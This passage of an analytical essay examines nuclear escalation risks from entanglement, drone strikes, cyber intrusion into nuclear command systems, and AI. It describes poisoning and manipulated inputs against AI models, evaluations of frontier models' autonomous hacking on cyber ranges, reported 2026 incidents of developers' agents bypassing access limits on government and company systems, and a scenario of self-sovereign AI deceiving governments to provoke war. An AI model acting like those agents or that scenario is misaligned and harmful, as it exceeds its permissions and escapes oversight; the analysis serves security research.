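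Kroenig and Massa call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma. A government in that position can surrender, negotiate, fight on with conventional weapons, send its submarines to sea, hide its mobile missiles or raise its nuclear alert level in the hope that the opponent backs down. If the opponent has a secure second strike, launching is almost always worse than any of these because it invites the attack the government is trying to avoid. They do not think a limited strike solves the problem either, because it frightens an opponent mainly through the threat of further strikes, and a state whose remaining weapons are vulnerable cannot make that threat convincingly. They add that "use it or lose it" contradicts the basic theory of deterrence, in which a secure second strike makes a nuclear attack irrational.

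They also ask readers to put themselves in the leaders' place. Russia regularly flies nuclear-capable bombers near the United States and its allies, yet no serious Western analyst would advise a president to respond with nuclear weapons. Why expect Beijing or Pyongyang to be more reckless? China had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, did not routinely give warheads to its missile units, and lacked a strong early-warning system. (Talmadge told Congress in the same month that Chinese exercises might now involve fitting warheads to missiles on a wide scale, so part of this picture was already changing.)

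A leader who wanted to fire first might not have time. If radar detected a bomber 100 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, the target state would have six minutes to identify it, inform its leaders, reach a decision and launch. It might have no warning of a stealth aircraft.

Kroenig and Massa cite a long historical record of entanglement that did not lead to nuclear use. American B-29s, the type that dropped the first atomic bombs, flew conventional raids in the Korean War and fought Soviet fighters there. Camera-equipped versions of other nuclear bombers crossed into Soviet airspace, and the Soviets shot some of them down. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft wrecked Iraq's command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. India used its nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 aircraft in conventional strikes during its clashes with Pakistan in 1999, 2002 and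 2019.

Some see benefits in entanglement. Dual-capable missiles increase the number of targets an attacker would have to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder. A state that is losing its nuclear forces may decide to make peace. An attacker may also avoid dual-use targets for fear of escalation, and China may have mixed its missiles partly for this reason. Russia, by contrast, seems to have put its nuclear and conventional forces together for economic and administrative reasons, according to a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study.

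### How much of the theory survives

Kroenig and Massa are right about an all-out first strike. China could not disarm the United States, so by the rule given earlier, striking first would make sense only if China's leaders were almost certain that an attack was imminent. Damage to a few radars and launchers could hardly justify such certainty.

The calculation is different for limited nuclear use. Suppose China's leaders think that, unless they escalate, they have a 60 per cent chance of losing the war and their hold on power, and they consider that loss half as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The expected harm of holding back is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent of the harm of a nuclear war. If a limited strike would either end the fighting with no further harm or bring on nuclear war, it is the better gamble only if its chance of failure is below 30 per cent. Few leaders could be that confident.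 But if China's leaders think defeat is 90 per cent likely and would be as bad for them as a nuclear war, a limited strike is the better gamble if its chance of success is above 10 per cent.

Kroenig and Massa accept that Kim Jong Un might reasonably use nuclear weapons if an invasion left him with nothing to lose, but they distinguish this logic from "use it or lose it". The two do differ, but entanglement could still lead leaders to believe they have nothing to lose, since attacks on dual-use systems could convince them that an opponent with limited aims had come to destroy their regime.

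The two sides disagree less than they appear to about what would happen short of nuclear use. Kroenig and Massa recommend that a threatened government instead take steps such as alerting bombers, dispersing missiles and making veiled nuclear threats. Acton expects largely the same steps but considers them dangerous because an opponent may misread them. Kroenig and Massa also concede that alerts and delegated launch authority could increase the risk of a nuclear accident, an argument they credit to Posen.

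Kroenig and Massa's historical cases mostly concern the use of dual-capable weapons, while Acton is more concerned with attacks on an opponent's warning and command systems. Among their cases, only the Gulf War involved anything similar, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The six-minute calculation also leaves out these attacks. It shows that a state could not launch before a bomb fell, but a government that has lost its warning satellites may have hours or days to draw the wrong conclusion. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought a large-scale war against each other, the situation the theory describes.

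The benefits Kroenig and Massa claim are also hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If attacks on dual-use systems carry almost no risk of nuclear escalation, fear of escalation is a poor reason to avoid them. Kroenig and Massa say the effect depends on how far leaders believe the theory, and they advise American planners to keep targeting such systems. Planners who followed this advice would give up the deterrent benefit.

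### Operation Spider Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine carried out the drone attack on Russian airfields described earlier. It had smuggled the drones close to the bases in lorries, which did more than the drones' technology to put the airfields within reach. The apparent targets were the long-range aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles at Ukraine.

The damage is disputed. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Russia admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire. Wan gives an estimated cost of $7 billion. His figure of 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers is only a rough guide because it comes from a commentary on the Russian website Pravda.ru.

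The role of AI is uncertain too. Wan's phrase about AI training could mean anything from recognising an aircraft to choosing where to hit it. Ukrainian officials said that pilots flew the drones remotely and that software took over when a drone lost its signal. The public record does not establish how many drones relied on the software or how much it decided. The attack is good evidence that cheap drones can damage a strategic air force, but weaker evidence that AI made this possible.

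Russia responded only with conventional weapons. On 6 June it fired many missiles and drones at Ukraine, which its defence ministry called a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Seven months earlier, Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine to allow nuclear use against aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one. A government looking for a pretext could have claimed that Spider Web met that condition.

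Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons to Ukraine's attack on its bombers. This supports Kroenig and Massa's view that damage to nuclear-capable weapons does not by itself produce a nuclear response, even when the victim has published a doctrine that might permit one. But several conditions of the theory that entanglement leads to escalation were missing. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up the attack with. Russia had been using the bombers against Ukraine, so Ukraine's conventional motive was obvious. Russia's missile submarines and ICBMs were untouched, and it could still detect an attack and give orders.

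An earlier incident was closer to Acton's scenario. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons then either, though the attacker again had none, and Russia had other radars.

The cases that did not lead to nuclear use still leave considerable doubt about the risk. Kroenig and Massa's examples can be counted as six: the Korean War, the flights over the Soviet Union, the Gulf War and the three clashes between India and Pakistan. Armavir and Spider Web bring the total to eight. If each episode had a 1 in 2 chance of leading to nuclear use, eight in a row would pass without it less than 1 per cent of the time, so the record rules out a risk that high. If the chance were 1 in 10, this would happen about 43 per cent of the time. The calculation treats the cases as alike and independent, which overstates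 what they show about a war between great powers, because most were much milder.

### What AI adds

AI could make attacks on strategic forces cheaper. At $5,000 each, the 117 drones used in Spider Web would have cost about $600,000, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the estimated $7 billion in damage. The comparison leaves out the cost of planning and smuggling, and the damage may have been much smaller. But even if the real ratio were a hundred times less favourable to the attacker, a state or armed group with modest funds could threaten aircraft that once only a major air force could reach. Software that guides a drone after it loses its radio link also makes jamming, one of the cheaper defences, less effective.

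Acton and colleagues warn that American forces could attack nuclear-armed Chinese missiles after mistaking them for conventional ones that look much the same. They do not discuss AI, but AI target recognition would face the same difficulty. A program trained on images can learn to recognize a DF-26 launcher, but if the nuclear and conventional versions are identical from outside, even a more accurate program could not tell them apart from images.

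When nuclear and conventional launchers look alike, an attacker that destroys more launchers is more likely to hit nuclear ones. Suppose a state has 100 identical launchers, of which 20 carry nuclear warheads. An attacker that destroys five at random has a 68 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher. If better software allows it to find and destroy ten, the chance rises to 90 per cent. AI might reduce this risk if it could identify nuclear launchers from where they had been, for example by linking a DF-21 to a nuclear brigade's base. But this would require continuous tracking, which would itself alarm the owner. Software that monitors an opponent's networks can also cause alarm, because the opponent may mistake spying on a dual-use system for sabotage.

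More actors can now reach strategic forces, which Wan considers a danger in itself. Ukraine reportedly did not tell Washington about Spider Web in advance, but Russia still had to judge whether the West was involved. A non-nuclear state can therefore affect relations between nuclear powers without consulting any of them. North Korea, like Russia, has a doctrine that connects non-nuclear states with nuclear powers. Since 2022, its law has allowed nuclear use against a non-nuclear state acting "in collusion" with a nuclear one.

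AI can also confuse a crisis without being part of a weapon. In May 2025, after India attacked what it said were terrorist bases in Pakistan, mainstream media in both countries carried false AI-generated material about strikes and captured territory. India's chief of defence staff said the armed forces had put substantial effort into countering false stories. The fighting stopped without nuclear use, but a fabricated report that an attack had destroyed nuclear-capable aircraft could cause some of the same fear as a real attack.

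### Acts without precedent

Wan argues more broadly that governments have little experience to draw on when judging such acts. In his example, a state manoeuvres without notice against another's dual-use satellite. Because states have no agreed view of what is normal, the attacker may consider this a minor nuisance while the owner considers it a threat to its nuclear command. Ministries within one government may disagree as well, particularly about space, where military, commercial and political interests overlap. Allies may also disagree, and their conflicting reactions would make it harder for an opponent to know where the limits are.

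Wan also worries about governments' confidence that they can control escalation. Some analysts describe American policy in Ukraine as "learning by doing" because Washington adjusted its response to Russian nuclear threats as it went along. Wan expects more of this as new weapons come into use, and fears that a government could find out where the nuclear threshold is only by crossing it.

The Cold War suggests that states can learn, since Soviet commanders became used to American bombers near their borders and did not treat each flight as the start of a nuclear war. But the bombers were familiar, and the same two governments faced each other for decades. States can learn much less from one covert drone attack, and each side may draw a different lesson from it. Ukraine and its supporters could conclude that nuclear-capable bombers are an acceptable target in a conventional war, while Russian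 leaders could conclude that their restraint invited the attack and that they must respond more harshly to the next one.

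## Cyber intrusion into nuclear command systems

Ukraine's drone attack was visible within hours, and its military purpose was fairly clear. A network intrusion can go unnoticed for months, and a state that finds one in its NC3 may be unable to tell its purpose. The intruder could be copying information about alerts and procedures, or preparing to block a launch order on the first day of a war.

### Spying or preparing to attack

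States have reasons to spy on an opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems and to sabotage them. Lindsay (2019) points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that these systems are a source of intelligence in peacetime and a counterforce target in wartime. Spying and sabotage begin in much the same way, since a saboteur has to explore a network before disabling any part of it.

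Intelligence agencies constantly probe foreign networks, so finding an intruder during a calm period is weak evidence that an opponent is planning a nuclear strike. Finding one during a crisis seems more sinister, but defenders may have found it only because they started looking harder. They could mistake an intrusion that began years ago for a new one.

Governments may also disagree about how serious spying is. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) reports that Chinese analysts regard even espionage inside China's NC3 as highly escalatory, while Russian analysts tend to think their own system is isolated enough to be fairly safe. An American agency that treated the two countries alike could badly misjudge China's reaction.

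There is little public evidence on how hard it is to break into nuclear command systems. The Diplomat's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) cites Defense Department tests of weapons under development, in which testers with fairly simple tools took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) adds that faulty components, and once a training tape loaded by mistake, have produced false signs of attack at NORAD. An attacker could in principle produce such signs deliberately. But NORAD caught its mistakes, and an attacker would need to gather detailed knowledge of the network without being detected.

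### A weapon that works only in secret

Gartzke and Lindsay are sceptical of most talk about cyberwar. They think cyber operations usually help states that are already strong and do little by themselves, but they make an exception for attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

A 2017 paper in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* starts from the observation that most weapons become less useful once an enemy learns about them, but nuclear weapons lose little because nobody can reliably stop them. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases. Each superpower therefore had a fair idea of how destructive a war would be. Such knowledge makes war less likely because wars often begin when two sides disagree about who would win. If they agree, they can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

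Cyber capabilities, by contrast, work only until the victim discovers them. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A detailed threat against an opponent's NC3 would therefore show the opponent what to fix, while a vague one would sound like a bluff. Because of this dilemma, which Gartzke and Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem, a state can use the capability to help win a war but not to deter one.

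If one state secretly gains the ability to block another's launch orders and the two then get into a crisis, neither sees a need to back down. The intruder has less to fear from war, and the target believes its deterrent is intact.

A hypothetical example shows how an intrusion could cause a war. Suppose winning a dispute is worth 1 to each state, backing down 0, and nuclear war −20. Each state should then stand firm only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that the other will back down. Now suppose one state's intrusion gives it a 90 per cent chance of preventing all retaliation. Its expected loss from war falls from 20 to 2, so it should stand firm if it is more than 67 per cent sure. If the intruder is 70 per cent sure and the target 96 per cent sure, both stand firm and war follows. Without the intrusion, the intruder would have backed down.

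Most earlier writers worried about attacks that the target notices, because these might lead it to use its weapons before losing them. Gartzke and Lindsay consider unnoticed attacks more dangerous. A target that knows it is weak may decide to compromise. They set out the possible outcomes according to whether there really is an intrusion, whether the target detects one, and whether it can repair the damage:

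| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| Target detects an intrusion but cannot repair the damage | The opponent can bluff, or the target may strike first | The intruder can coerce, or the target may strike first |
| Target detects an intrusion and believes it has repaired the damage | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

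A false alarm about an intrusion may come from a faulty security program or from an opponent trying to spread fear. After a real intrusion, repairing the damage restores the military balance, but the target has still learned something about the other side's intentions.

The danger is greatest between unequal states, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state is better able to break into the other's command system and has more to gain, because blocking launch orders to a small arsenal might prevent retaliation altogether. The weaker state may take great risks because it believes its weapons protect it. Allies can increase the danger, since a country that relies on another's nuclear weapons may act boldly without knowing that an opponent has disabled them.

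States have apparently wanted such capabilities for a long time. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents on an alleged American programme called CANOPY WING, which included using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have tried this except as the opening of a first strike to destroy the Soviet weapons, because the Soviets would eventually recover and expect another attack.

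The weak point in Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is how confident an intruder could be. Nobody can rehearse an attack on an opponent's real NC3, and a routine update may remove the intruder's access. If the intruder in the example thought it had a 50 per cent chance of preventing retaliation, it would have to be 91 per cent sure that the target would back down, almost as sure as in an ordinary crisis. Nuclear powers also know that such intrusions are possible and may be more careful as a result, though Gartzke and Lindsay expect them to underestimate their own vulnerability. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the overall effect as a slight increase in a risk that is still tiny.

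### How the network is built

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), Schneider argues that writers on both sides have neglected the structure of the networks. She draws on percolation theory, which studies how many points or connections a network can lose before it stops working. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them degrades slowly. A network that sends everything through a few large hubs is faster and easier to control, but losing one hub may disable most of it. Nuclear command has few nodes on purpose, so that a rogue officer cannot order a launch.

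*Central nodes* make deliberate escalation more tempting, especially if the nuclear network is separate from conventional ones, because the attacker then knows what it is hitting and can be fairly sure of the effect. If the same nodes also serve conventional forces, Schneider thinks inadvertent escalation is the greater danger, because an opponent may attack them only to win a conventional battle. This is close to what Acton calls misinterpreted warning.

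A network of many small nodes is hard to disable, but if it serves both nuclear and conventional forces, its complexity makes the effects of a fault hard for both attackers and operators to predict. Schneider expects this to raise the risk of accidental nuclear use. The safest design has many nodes and no conventional role, but it is also the most expensive and least efficient.

Adding data hubs protects a network against a shutdown but gives an intruder more places to plant false information. Suppose an intruder has a 1 in 100 chance of getting into any given hub. If the network has one hub, the intruder has a 1 in 100 chance of being able to shut down the whole network. If it has three independent hubs, any of which could keep the network running alone, the chance of shutting down all three falls to one in a million. But the chance that the intruder gets into at least one hub and can feed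 it false data rises to about 3 in 100.

American warning and intelligence networks once relied on a few specialised satellites. They now have many sensors, so losing one matters less, and software can compare their data and discard readings that do not fit the rest. But the data go to a few large processing centres that serve both nuclear and conventional users.

Schneider worries most about attacks on trust in data. Shutting down a processing centre is difficult and would probably have only a brief effect, because the centre should have backup power and manual procedures. An intruder who alters the data doesn't need to shut the centre down. Operators who discover a few false entries may start to distrust everything they see, and crews already on high alert might mistake a malfunction for an attack. Schneider considers command nodes more dangerous targets in principle, but so hard to reach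 that manipulated data are more likely to cause a disaster.

Schneider's claims about network structure are hypotheses that are hard to test because real command networks are secret. Distrust could also make leaders more cautious, since leaders who doubt their screens should also doubt a report of incoming missiles. Schneider acknowledges that people have so far been very careful about possible false alarms. The risk is higher if leaders also doubt that their orders will get through, because waiting for better information might then leave them unable to retaliate.

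### What players did with a cyber weapon

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to study how people might react to weaknesses in NC3. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state with an equally powerful neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and claims the territory. In the second, the neighbour invades and mobilises its nuclear forces.

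The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Some were in both positions, and some were in neither. The researchers described the exploit as very likely to work, but for an unknown length of time.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
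|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | not given one | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had an exploit. If the four groups were about the same size, that is roughly nine teams. Half of all the teams had an exploit, so if it made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had one is about 1 in 500. The differences in nuclear alerts during the first scenario are less convincing because they amount to only a few teams in each group.

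The vulnerability encouraged nuclear restraint, the opposite of what many theorists feared. No team's written plan linked nuclear use to fear of a cyber attack. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second believed it had increased nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their weapons would work. This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's view that a state aware of its weakness may become more willing to compromise.

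Some teams reacted to the vulnerability more dangerously, by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch or by automating retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Such an order would reduce the benefit of a cyber attack, but it could turn a computer intrusion into a nuclear war.

Schneider and colleagues think overconfidence in the exploit is the greater danger. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyber attack on its NC3. About half of those 39 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. The players' trust in the exploit is only partly evidence of overconfidence, because the researchers had told them it would probably work. The teams without the exploit provide better evidence, because about 30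 per cent of them planned an attack on the neighbour's NC3 in the second scenario, although nobody had told them they could carry one out.

The game had no live opponent, so it shows what an emboldened attacker might plan but not whether the target would have fought back or given way. The researchers deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Only 16 per cent of the players reported nuclear expertise, and none faced the consequences of being wrong. The results are most useful for comparing the four conditions and are weak evidence of how often real governments would use nuclear weapons.

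### The record of restraint

Real cyber operations have rarely led to fighting. Schneider's article reviews statistical studies of cyber incidents, research on cyber attacks during conventional wars, other wargames and survey experiments. Together they suggest that cyber operations do not make crises more violent and sometimes help to calm them. Researchers have suggested that this is because the physical damage is usually slight and temporary, and because a hacked network angers people less than a bombing does. A government may also choose a cyber operation instead of a military strike. Many players in the wargame likewise justified using the exploit as a less escalatory option.

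Not everyone accepts this reading of the record. *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (Buchanan 2017) disputes the political scientist Joshua Rovner's 2017 argument that states can use cyber capabilities in public with little blowback. The record is also subject to selection bias, since states choose their targets and may avoid those most likely to respond with military force. The many mild reactions to spying, theft and power cuts are good evidence about such operations, but not about an attack on a nuclear-armed state's launch system during a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay would expect the same mild record, since their argument applies only to the rare crisis in which nuclear threats are already serious.

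The attack on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network on 24 February 2022 is one of the few public cases close to military command. Wan thinks the target was probably the Ukrainian military's satellite communications. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The company said the attack was confined to one consumer-oriented part of the network and did not reach the government users it served directly. However, a Ukrainian official described a huge loss in communications at the start of the war, according to a news report listed in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

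The case fits the sceptics' view that cyber attacks mainly support conventional force. The timing suggests that the attackers wanted to disrupt communications just as the troops moved in. The attack also spilled over into countries that were not at war, including members of NATO, and none responded with force. But it did not affect any state's NC3, and Ukraine was already facing an invasion, so the cyber attack itself could do little to escalate the conflict.

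Wan also mentions cyber operations during the war in Ukraine that interfered with satellites and set off false missile alarms. These incidents resemble the nuclear danger more closely than the Viasat outage does. A false alarm in Ukraine sends people to shelters, but in a conflict between nuclear powers, a similar intrusion into early-warning systems could lead a government to prepare its nuclear forces.

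### When the target is an AI model

AI components give an intruder another target besides ordinary software and equipment. In 2020, Johnson and Krabill called the effect of AI on nuclear security largely theoretical, and no government has publicly reported an attack on an AI model in its NC3. Distinguishing the possible faults is still useful because they affect detection and repair in different ways.

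An intruder who alters the examples used to train a program to recognise missiles may cause it to misread certain signals while performing normally on everything else. Engineers may find no faulty line of code, because the error is spread across the numbers calculated during training. The error remains even after the intruder is removed from the network. The owner may have to work out which data to trust and then train the model again.

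Testing can miss such a fault if it appears only in rare conditions. If it affects 1 input in 100,000, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 300,000 inputs. Testers who know what to look for can choose inputs that are more likely to reveal the fault, but there are few real recordings of a nuclear attack, the event that matters most.

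In an attack with *manipulated inputs*, an opponent alters what a sensor receives so that the model misclassifies it. Johnson and Krabill imagine a recognition system that mistakes an airliner for a military target, although a person looking at the same image would probably see the error. Engineers who inspected the model afterwards would find it unchanged.

In either case the interference may leave no visible trace. The owner sees only that the model made a mistake, and such models also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with them. A government whose AI model fails during a crisis therefore has to decide whether there was an intruder at all, rather than whether a known intruder came to spy or to attack, and it may blame an opponent that did nothing.

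These faults would increase the likelihood of two of the more dangerous outcomes Gartzke and Lindsay describe: the target fails to detect a compromise, or detects it but can't repair it in time. But the owner may retrain or replace the model for unrelated reasons, and the attacker may never learn whether the fault survived. This uncertainty should make attackers cautious, though the wargame teams that planned attacks they had no known way to carry out are a reason to doubt that.

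AI can also strengthen the defence by looking for unusual activity on a network and, as Schneider notes, by helping to maintain a picture of events when some sensors have failed. Its value depends heavily on the number of false alarms. If a program checks a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a million, it will raise about one false alarm a day, or about 365 for every real intrusion if intrusions occur once a year. Defenders can manage this in peacetime, when they have days to check each alert. In a crisis they may have minutes, and an alert from the program may be their only evidence of an intrusion.

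## AI agents in cyber operations and the problem of who attacked

A government that finds an intruder in a military network wants to know who sent it. If the intruder is an AI agent, the intrusion may be unintended, and the victim may notice it before the agent's operator does. How much this matters for nuclear weapons depends on what agents can do, how quickly investigators can trace them, and what the victim believes in the meantime.

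### What agents can do in tests

The best public measurements of AI cyber capabilities come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it. Across its attempts, the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

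A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment. AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long an expert would take. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The two strongest models have since exceeded that trend, but AISI can no longer measure by how much because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

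The newest result is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Two OpenAI models found their own way through Zero Energy, a range with stronger security than the earlier ones and no route planted by its designers.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
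| The Last Ones (May) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. With so few attempts, the rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the change on Zero Energy could not. Even so, a model with a true success rate of only 78 per cent would complete all 12 runs about one time in 20. Irregular, a security firm working with OpenAI, found a similar jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 offensive challenges, compared with 34 for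 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a set-up error let the models start deeper inside the network than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on cyber defence, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team. The two statements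 are compatible, since AISI was describing the models' skill and Haigh was describing their chances against active defenders.

### From a company network to nuclear command

None of these ranges imitates NC3. Parts of real NC3 are old, isolated from the internet or classified, so a model's training data will include little about them. AISI's agents also start with a connection to the network, whereas an attacker targeting an isolated system first needs a supplier, a maintenance worker or a spy to carry something in. Zero Energy resembles a military network more than most companies' networks do in that it uses no cloud services, but the models' task was to take over ordinary Windows computers.

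The attacker also cannot rehearse on the real system, as described earlier. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers add that a test could set off an accidental nuclear war, and that some states have backup systems meant to retaliate even after a successful cyber attack. Both problems remain however good the attacker's software becomes.

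For now, agents are less likely to reach NC3 itself than the systems around it, such as a commercial satellite service that also carries military traffic or a defence ministry's public website. An intrusion there could alarm a government that did not know who was responsible or what else the intruder had reached, even though it would not stop a launch order.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI developers' agents reached external systems without permission, apparently during training and testing. The most serious case OpenAI has found was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were involved, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own.

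An Australian case took much longer to come out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June and bypassed its access limits. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a summary of Associated Press reporting by the Russian news site The Insider. The company said it had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records.

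Agents also used American government websites in unauthorised ways. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* that former officials had warned of such intrusions in August. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes three episodes from the summer. One agent tried and failed to break into the Education Department's civil rights site. Another used login details it had found online to fetch census data that were already public, and others posted public data from the financial regulator on an online forum. OpenAI said none of this was a breach and that it had told the agencies in recent weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

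Researchers at Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI, and several other organisations independently found part of this by searching public web archives for traces of agents. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports another crude and unsuccessful attack, on Canada's national archives, and aggressive probing of sites including those of the White House and the Department of War. The researchers found no case in these data where an agent obtained non-public information, and they could not firmly link all of the activity to OpenAI.

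The damage to governments was slight, and none of the incidents is known to have touched a nuclear system. The delays in identifying the attacker are more worrying. A victim that noticed an attack got an answer about a week after it ended. Australia waited months, and its Education Department's own checks found no effect on the department's site or databases. A president deciding whether to launch before missiles land has less than ten minutes. Most of the steps that could lead to that decision take longer, perhaps days, but an answer that takes a week may still come too late.

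### Knowing it was AI without knowing who

In the autumn, three governments reported attacks that appeared to involve AI. The European Commission detected one on 22 October. Canada discovered a breach of its export permit system on 25 November, and Britain's pensions department took some of its services offline two days later. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada named no attacker and did not link its case to the European ones. Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system* reports that companies use the Canadian system to apply to export military goods, among other things. Both a foreign intelligence service and a criminal would therefore have had a motive to breach it.

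In Britain's case, evidence that AI was used came before any public evidence of who was responsible. Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham inferred the use of AI from the "speed and nature" of the activity. This inference is reasonable, but it is not a forensic finding. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* adds that, according to the NCSC, recent AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the attackers' only advantages over ordinary criminals were speed, persistence and low cost.

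As more attackers use AI, finding that an AI carried out an attack will reveal less about who directed it. Investigators have often relied on human habits, such as working hours, language and preferred tools, to identify attackers. Two states that use the same commercial model may leave similar traces.

A commercial model may also leave better evidence, because the company that runs it can keep records. In September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's coding assistant against about 30 organisations, and the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said that 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign had run without direct human control, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*. Michal Wozniak, an independent security analyst, thought the episode had been exaggerated and called it advanced automation. Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute because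 Anthropic did not name the targets. If the hackers had run a freely available model on their own machines, no AI company would have had records of its use.

### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party sets off a war between two other states. Nuclear strategists have usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group with something to gain. An ally might, for example, provoke a crisis to draw a powerful protector into its dispute.

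In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda suggests that an AI system could be the third party that sets off a catalytic war. He considers "self-sovereign" AI, meaning systems that earn enough to pay for their own computing and keep running without human involvement. Earlier writers on AI and catalytic war had mostly assumed that humans would control the machines.

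Such a system would not need access to nuclear weapons. Panda imagines it paying a militia to start violence on a disputed border between two nuclear states, or forging messages from one government to another. In his most detailed scenario, it spends years posing online as an independent expert on one state's missiles. Journalists cite the account, and a rival's intelligence service comes to trust it. During a crisis, the system publishes false evidence that the state has moved warheads to a forward base, and the rival raises its alert level.

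The argument holds only if the system has the necessary skills, can survive outside anyone's control, and has a motive or makes a suitable error, and if a government in a crisis believes what it sees.

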